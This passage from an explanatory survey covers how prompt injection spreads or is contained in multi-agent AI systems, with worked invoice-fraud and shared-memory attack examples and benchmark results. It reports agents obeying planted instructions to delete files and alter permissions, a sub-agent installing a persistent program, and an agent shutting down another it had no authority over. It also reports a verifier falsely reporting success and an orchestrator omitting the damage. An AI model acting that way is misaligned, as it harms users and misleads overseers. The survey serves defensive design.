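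Multi-CaMeL avoids the leak through repeated attempts because it doesn't retry failed programs. But its guarantee is weaker than the property that Garby and colleagues proved for their own language. Branch steering would violate that property.

### Shared memory and peer-to-peer messages

In a tree of agents, untrusted data moves between agents only when a parent calls a child or a child returns an answer, so the interpreter can check every transfer. Peters-Gill and colleagues think their method could extend to systems where an agent has several parents, as long as each new parent starts a fresh conversation with it. If the agent remembered earlier conversations, text from one parent's data could influence its plan for another parent.

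*Compaction Laundering* (2026) shows how strong that influence can be. Coding agents often shorten a long conversation into a summary that serves as their memory. The study planted a rule against touching certain files in a tool's output, gave the resulting summary to a fresh agent, and asked for a change to one of those files. The agent followed the planted rule almost as reliably as one from the user. It avoided the file in 92% of 48 runs, compared with 98% when the user had stated the rule and 6% when nobody had.

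Shared memory makes an injection's route harder to see, because the agent that saves a note may never send a message to the agent that acts on it, and a check on messages between agents would then miss the note. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a poisoned note can sit unused for several rounds, move from one agent's private memory into a shared store, and reach another agent when the note looks relevant to a new task.

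On one set of simulated tasks, a filter that checks notes only when an agent retrieves them had a successful defence rate of 65.0%. The rate rose to 88.4% with a system that also checks notes when agents save, share and reuse them. That system's guard learned during the test from feedback based on the correct answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

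Another approach is to record what each note came from. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a summary of a poisoned document stays linked to the document, so software can block a risky action that relies on the summary. This resembles the labels in multi-CaMeL, but the researchers tested it only on synthetic tasks that came with correct information about which sources to distrust. The record also has to exist from the start because, as the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, nobody can recover a note's lost origin from its wording.

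Labels can survive messages between agents without a tree, provided that all the messages go through software that tracks them. In a test described in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), one agent passed an untrusted instruction to another through such software, which blocked the second agent's sensitive action. The protection doesn't cover an agent that sends a paraphrase of the instruction by another route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the underlying requirement that no request may bypass the checkpoint, called complete mediation, among the basic principles of computer security.

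Peer-to-peer systems may also have no single user whose request determines what counts as trusted. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) uses the example of a tenant's assistant contacting a letting agency's agent to show that visibility along a chain of agents usually ends at a company's boundary. The agency can't see the labels inside the tenant's system and has no strong reason to believe any labels it receives. The safest course is for each side to treat the other's messages as untrusted data. The two agents could still exchange dates and prices, but neither could act on a request from the other unless its own planner had allowed for it in advance.

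## The design conditions that decide between spread and containment

Two systems with the same number of agents can respond very differently to the same planted email. Six questions about a system's design are a better guide to risk than its number of agents, and a builder can answer most of them from the code and settings without staging an attack.

| Question | Favours spread | Favours containment |
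|---|---|---|
| Who reads untrusted content? | An agent that chooses actions or has powerful tools | A model with no tools |
| What crosses each boundary between agents? | Free text | Opaque values, or typed values that software checks |
| Who holds which privileges? | Sub-agents inherit everything their parent has | Each agent has only what its job needs |
| When does the system fix its plan? | After reading, or never | Before reading |
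| What enforces the limits? | Instructions in a prompt | Ordinary software |
| Does provenance survive each hop? | A report looks like the sub-agent's own work | Labels travel with the data, and software checks them |

One weak boundary between agents can defeat the protection from the others, because attackers can choose which one to target. If five sub-agents return numbers and a sixth returns prose, the attacker only has to place text where the sixth will read it. Error messages, shared memory and copied conversation history count as boundaries too.

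The conditions also protect against different things. Keeping free text away from the agent that chooses actions lowers reach. Dividing privileges lowers harm, and it also lowers reach if a hijacked agent then has to get another agent to act. Fixing the plan early prevents an injection from adding new actions, but the injection can still supply false values.

### Paying an emailed invoice

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice that a regular supplier has just emailed. The assistant can search the mailbox, send email, look up supplier records and pay from the company's account. The real invoice is for €1,200, but an attacker has got a doctored version into the mailbox.

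In the simplest design, one agent has all the tools. If it obeys instructions planted in the invoice, the attacker can use every one of them.

A builder might instead give an orchestrator three sub-agents (a mail reader, a payment agent and a mail sender) but let all of them share the full set of tools. A hijacked mail reader can then make a payment itself, without the orchestrator's approval. If the mail reader doesn't follow the planted text but quotes it in its report, the orchestrator or the payment agent could still follow it. The attacker has the same route as before and some new ones, so splitting the work spreads the attack in this design.

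Dividing the privileges changes this. If the mail reader can only read mail, it has to get the orchestrator to order the payment and the payment agent to carry it out. Orchestrators do sometimes pass on such requests, as the fake error messages showed, but software now limits the harm. If the builder removes the mail sender, no injected text can make the system send an email, although a few words could still leak out through a payment's reference field.

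In a system with a planner and a quarantined reader, the planner writes the steps before anything opens the invoice: find it, extract the amount and account number, and pay.

| What the attacker wants | One agent with all tools | Free-text sub-agents, shared privileges | Free-text sub-agents, divided privileges | Planner and quarantined reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail sent to an outsider | Possible if the agent obeys | Possible if any agent that sees the text obeys | Possible if the orchestrator orders it and the sender complies | Not possible, because the plan has no such step |
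| An extra payment | Possible if the agent obeys | Possible if any agent that sees the text obeys | Possible if the orchestrator orders it and the payment agent complies | Not possible, because the plan has one payment |
| This payment sent to another account | Possible if the agent believes the invoice | Possible if the agents believe the invoice | Possible if the agents believe the invoice | Possible unless a policy checks the account |
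| A false amount | Possible if the agent believes the invoice | Possible if the agents believe the invoice | Possible if the agents believe the invoice | Possible unless a policy checks the amount |

The false amount gets through in all four designs because no agent has to follow an injected instruction for it to work. The doctored invoice gives the total as €1,900, and a reader that works correctly extracts that figure. Requiring the field to contain a number keeps sentences out of it but doesn't ensure that the amount is correct.

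Catching the false amount requires information from another source. If the company has a purchase order for €1,200, software could refuse any payment more than 10% above it, which would limit the attacker's gain to €120. This rule works with any of the four designs, and for this attack it matters more than the choice between them. An electricity bill has no agreed amount to check against, so a person would have to approve it or the company would have to accept the risk up to some cap.

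The account number is easier to protect because it rarely changes. The payment tool can take it from the supplier records instead of the email.

That also suggests a simpler way to improve the design with divided privileges. The mail reader could return only a supplier from a fixed list, an amount and a date, and software could reject anything else. The orchestrator could still choose each step as it went, but the attacker's sentences would no longer reach it. For a task this predictable, the restriction would give much of the protection of a strict planner without a special interpreter, provided that no error message or shared note passed the attacker's text to the orchestrator.

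ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a commercial system that comes close to this. Its agents approve or deny employees' requests for access to company systems. Quarantined agents read the employees' reasons and usually turn them into a choice from a fixed list, which goes to a privileged agent, but sometimes they send a cleaned-up summary instead. The company's claim that a fully compromised quarantined agent "has nowhere to go" is true of the agent's tools but not of its summary, which goes to the agent that grants access. When a summary is sent, the protection depends on a model removing every command from the text, so the system meets the condition for containment only on requests where the quarantined agent sends a choice from the list.

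### What sub-agents inherit

Popular software comes close to giving sub-agents shared privileges by default, though this may sound like an obvious mistake. A new sub-agent can inherit its parent's tools, context, or both.

*When Child Inherits* examines this in OpenClaw. In the version tested, a sub-agent could receive its parent's chat history and tool settings, and every tool except four for managing sessions. The researchers left most settings at their defaults but turned on command-line access.

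In one test of whether context carries over to sub-agents, the main agent was told to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". It was then told to create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. Nobody mentioned the file to the sub-agent, but it read the file out when a message contained the keyword. An injection in the parent's context could spread the same way, without any agent writing it into a report or a request, so a filter on messages between agents would not catch it.

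Copying context also makes an injection harder to remove. If someone finds one and deletes it from the parent agent's context, existing sub-agents keep their copies. The researchers propose a shared log of withdrawn material that each agent would have to check before acting.

In a test of inherited tools, a sub-agent with an unrelated starting task made a disguised program executable, ran it and set it to start whenever the user logged in. In another test, an agent that reported Bitcoin prices shut down a second agent when asked to, though it had no authority over that agent. An attacker could exploit this behavior to shut down an agent that monitors the others.

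The researchers reproduced these weaknesses with models from five other vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2. The tests show that OpenClaw's software didn't stop the actions. But because the researchers gave the instructions themselves and reported demonstrations rather than success rates, the tests don't show how often planted text would get an agent to take these actions.

Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each sub-agent with a prompt for its role instead of the parent's full context, so an injection spreads only if the parent includes it in that prompt. The researchers attribute this protection mostly to missing features, since neither framework enforces a rule about what a sub-agent may inherit. A later version could remove the protection unintentionally.

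Claude Code separates context better than it separates tools. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, an ordinary sub-agent starts with a fresh context, without the parent's conversation, but by default it inherits most of the parent's tools, including those from connected outside services. A developer can limit a sub-agent to a list of tools. Anthropic's guide for building applications on the same software warns that leaving out this list grants the sub-agent every tool available to sub-agents.

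Some settings also override the developer's restrictions. If the main conversation runs in a mode that skips permission requests, its sub-agents run in that mode too, even if their own settings are stricter. When the user approves a background sub-agent's permission request for the rest of the session, the approval applies to the whole session, including the main conversation, so one agent's request can expand what the others may do.

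Claude Code can also create a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the entire conversation and has the same tools as its parent. The model can start forks on its own unless the user turns this off. If the parent has already read a planted email, the fork starts with that email in its context.

In Codex, sub-agents inherit the current sandbox policy, which limits what they can do on the computer. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex also reapplies any changes the user has made to the parent's settings during the session. A sub-agent of a tightly restricted parent is therefore tightly restricted too, but delegating a risky document to a sub-agent doesn't by itself ensure that a more restricted agent reads it.

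A safer rule would let a sub-agent have a tool only if its parent has it and its own job requires it:

tools(child) ⊆ tools(parent) ∩ tools(role)

*When Child Inherits* proposes a registry that would enforce this. It would fix each sub-agent's list of tools when the sub-agent starts, and software would check every call against that list. In the invoice example, the mail reader would lack the payment tool even if its parent had it.

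However, the list has to reflect what the tools can actually do. Anthropic's example code reviewer has no file-editing tools but can still change files through the command line.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

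- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

In Meta's example, an attacker wants to use an email assistant to steal private mail. The developer can stop the attack by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, running it without access to sensitive data, letting it send only to trusted recipients, or having a person check each draft. None of these defenses requires an estimate of how well the model resists injection.

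The difficulty for teams is that Meta counts the properties of one agent in one session, and describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. Most sub-agents start with a fresh context window. A developer could therefore check each agent in the invoice team separately and find nothing wrong:

| Agent | What it does | Properties on a narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Reads strangers' emails in a private mailbox | A and B |
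| Orchestrator | Reads reports from its own sub-agents | B |
| Payment agent | Uses the company's account on the orchestrator's orders | B and C |

No agent has all three properties, but a stranger's text can travel from the mail reader through the orchestrator to the payment agent. The attack in OMNI-LEAK took a similar path, from the SQL agent to the notification agent.

It is a mistake to trust a message from another agent without considering what influenced it. If the developer counts any text derived from the email as untrustworthy, the orchestrator and the payment agent both gain property A. The payment agent then has all three properties and needs supervision. When agents exchange free text, it is safest to assume that A spreads with every message.

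This is arguably what Meta intended. Meta describes the goal as preventing an attack from completing the path from A to B to C, and that path can run through several agents. The rule still works for a team of agents if the developer applies it to the whole path, but its wording about sessions makes it easy to read more narrowly.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. Any injected text would remain in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out. In a multi-agent system, this works only if the agent also loses the ability to delegate to another agent that can still communicate with the outside.

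The data can still be false after the path is broken. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover less severe effects of injection, such as misinformation in an answer, and that a person may approve an action without reading the warning. Someone who sees "Pay €1,900 to the usual supplier?" could easily approve a false invoice.

### Limits in a prompt and limits in software

A developer can tell the payment agent never to act on requests from an email, or can write software that blocks the payment. The instruction is easier to add and often helps a lot. Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, added about 500 tokens of security guidelines to the prompts of every sub-agent in a coding assistant. Failures fell from 19.48% to 2.60% in single-message attacks and from 24 of 32 to 15 of 32 in attacks that ran over several messages.

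These attackers seem to have talked to the assistant directly, so the results may not carry over to planted text. But the weakness they found probably does. When direct requests stopped working, they disguised harmful ones as part of the assistant's normal work, and the fake error messages fooled orchestrators the same way.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a more general argument for limits outside the model. A model could read exactly the same text in two runs, written by an authorised person in one and by an attacker in the other. A fixed rule based only on the text and the user's request must give the same decision in both runs, so it either allows the attacker's action or blocks the legitimate one.

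If a developer adds the author's name to the prompt, ordinary software has supplied the missing information, and the model may still ignore it. So training and prompts can't guarantee a rule that depends on who wrote something. They may still help, since most attackers don't write text identical to an authorised person's.

Claude Code uses limits of both types. Software scans each sub-agent's final report and marks text that imitates the program's own messages. The report arrives under a header stating that any instructions in the report do not carry the user's authority. The header works only if the model follows it. Every tool call also goes through permission checks, which apply whether or not the model has been misled. According to Anthropic's documentation, the scan "isn't a substitute for restricting what a subagent can reach".

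### Four defences against fourteen attacks

Paul and Nandy tested several of these conditions together on their six-agent system. They added four defences to a system that already had protective prompts:

- Signing: each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of who contributed to it.
- Boundary filters: software checks the format and length of each message, and a small classifier looks for instructions.
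- Privileges by role: software limits each agent to the tools its job needs.
- Anomaly detection: a separate agent watches for unusual patterns of communication.

With all four, the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, or from about 218 of 700 attempts to 29. The table shows how often each category of attack succeeded.

| Defence | Direct from the user | Through tool outputs | Through messages between agents | Against the orchestrator's coordination |
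|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With boundary filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With privileges by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked well against every category of attack, which is good evidence for combining them. Limiting privileges stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool, but attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time. An attacker could still do damage with permitted tools or by corrupting an agent's output, for example by falsifying an invoice amount.

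The size of the improvement is less certain. The weights that produce the 31.2% baseline from the four categories give about 3.2% for the combined defences, not 4.2%. The boundary filters also had no effect on messages between agents, which is odd because they check every message that enters or leaves an agent.

More importantly, the attacks didn't adapt to the defences. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 texts for each kind of attack and revised the ones that failed against the protective prompts, but didn't revise them again to get past the four defences. The filters' classifier resembles the detectors that adaptive attackers broke in the tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, so the 9.5% would probably rise against a determined attacker. Limits on tools would hold up better because an attack's wording can't change them.

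The baseline is probably too high for a current system, since it takes the worst of three older models for each kind of attack.

Filtering tool outputs and removing unnecessary tools would also help a single agent. The results show that these defences make a team safer, but not that a defended team is safer than a defended single agent, because there was no single agent for comparison.

The defences added a small delay, 225 milliseconds in a workflow that took 4.8 seconds, but false alarms could be a larger problem. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, a workflow with 15 messages has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977^15). Paul and Nandy don't report how many legitimate tasks the defended system completed.

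### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets the recipient confirm that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an attacker from impersonating an agent or changing a message on the way.

Signing doesn't stop the invoice attack. The mail reader opens the doctored invoice, writes a report containing the attacker's account number and signs it with its own key. The signature is valid because the mail reader did write the report. The attacker deceived the agent and didn't need to impersonate it. In Paul and Nandy's results, signing left attacks through tool outputs at 43%.

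This makes their best result for signing hard to explain. One of their four attacks through messages uses a compromised agent that puts instructions in its own output, and such an agent could sign its messages like any other. Another floods the recipient with so much text that it stops following its original instructions. Paul and Nandy don't list flooding among the attacks that signing prevents, and it succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If signing had not changed that rate but had stopped the other three attacks completely, the average for the category would have been 7%, not the reported 2.8%. The record of contributors may explain some of the reduction, but they tested it only together with the signatures.

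Proof of identity can even increase harm. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tests this with a benchmark called TrustFork, in which an orchestrator can consult four sub-agents, one of which secretly has a risky goal. The researchers tried a defence that proves to the orchestrator that each sub-agent's displayed model and family are genuine. With Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator, the average harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 out of 100 in one agent framework and from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, but hardly changed in a third (16.7 to 16.9). The researchers think proof of identity made the risky sub-agent more credible, even though it only confirmed which model had written the advice, not whether the advice was safe.

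### Recording who influenced an action

A record of everyone who influenced a message is more useful than proof of who sent it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt build their defence, Conflux, on such a record. Conflux allows an action only if every person or agent that influenced it has permission to take that action:

allow(a) only if every u in influencers(a) may do a

If Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a report by Ben, both of them need permission to update the record. Reading more sources can reduce what the agent may do but never increase it. Software can enforce this version of the rule of thumb from Willison and Bista's exchange, using permissions from the organisation's existing access controls.

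The order of work matters under this rule. If the agent finishes Ava's task before it opens Ben's report, Ben can't have influenced the task, so his lack of permission doesn't block it. Committing to a plan before reading the report has a similar benefit.

However, the rule would block the invoice payment if applied literally, because the supplier influenced the amount and has no right to pay money out of the user's account. The user could avoid this by naming a purchase order and taking the amount from company records, but then the assistant would hardly need the invoice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that their defence can block legitimate tasks and make no claim about how many it completes.

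Conflux provably admits no action that a recorded influencer lacks permission to take, but this guarantee doesn't cover influencers missing from the record. If the mail reader's report lists only the mail reader as its author, Conflux doesn't check the supplier's permissions and the payment goes through. Each summary, note and delegated request therefore has to carry forward the full list of influences, which is why the two-channel repair for teams of CaMeL agents also has to preserve labels. So far, Conflux has been tested only through proofs, checks of small models and AgentDojo tests that only read data, so nobody has shown how well it blocks harmful actions in practice.

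### When the checker reads the same page

Adding a second agent to check the first helps only if the attack that fools the first doesn't also fool the second.

In one TrustFork run, the user asked for Python advice from a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator ran on Minimax-M3 and the sub-agents on Minimax-M2.5. The worker fetched the page and deleted the file. The verifier then fetched the page separately, confirmed that the worker had the right title, headings and topics, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator gave the user the advice without mentioning the missing file.

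The two agents had separate contexts and fetched the page separately, but they shared a model, a source and the ability to delete files. The verifier checked the summary correctly, but it had no reason to look for a deletion, and reading the page exposed it to the attack.

In this staged test, one of the four sub-agents had private instructions to pursue the attacker's goal. Two agents obeyed, so at least one did so without those instructions. A single run can't show how often this happens.

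In another run, the verifier caused harm that the worker had avoided. The user asked for a file to be made read-only, but the system's memory contained a planted instruction to make a different file writable by everyone. The worker changed only the correct file. The verifier followed the planted instruction and then reported that everything was fine. Adding a verifier had given the attacker another agent to hijack, one that could both change files and approve the result.

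Checking seems to help on average. Across the eight orchestrators tested in the main framework, the system adopted unsafe advice in 63.8% of tasks without an independent check and 34.9% of tasks with one. But the orchestrators mostly decided when to check, so the tasks with checks may have been easier or handled by more careful orchestrators.

Using a model from a different family may make the check more independent. When a sub-agent from the same family as the orchestrator supplied the correction, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. These rates measure whether the orchestrator accepted the correction, not whether the two models would fall for the same injection. The public competition found that attacks that work on one model often work on others.

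Checking a different source of information probably protects better than using a different model. A second agent that reads the doctored invoice will confirm the €1,900 figure, whichever company trained its model. A check against the purchase order will expose the discrepancy, and ordinary software can do it without reading any of the attacker's sentences. The check also has to come before the payment. In TrustFork runs where all four sub-agents reported and evidence arrived against one of them, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards.
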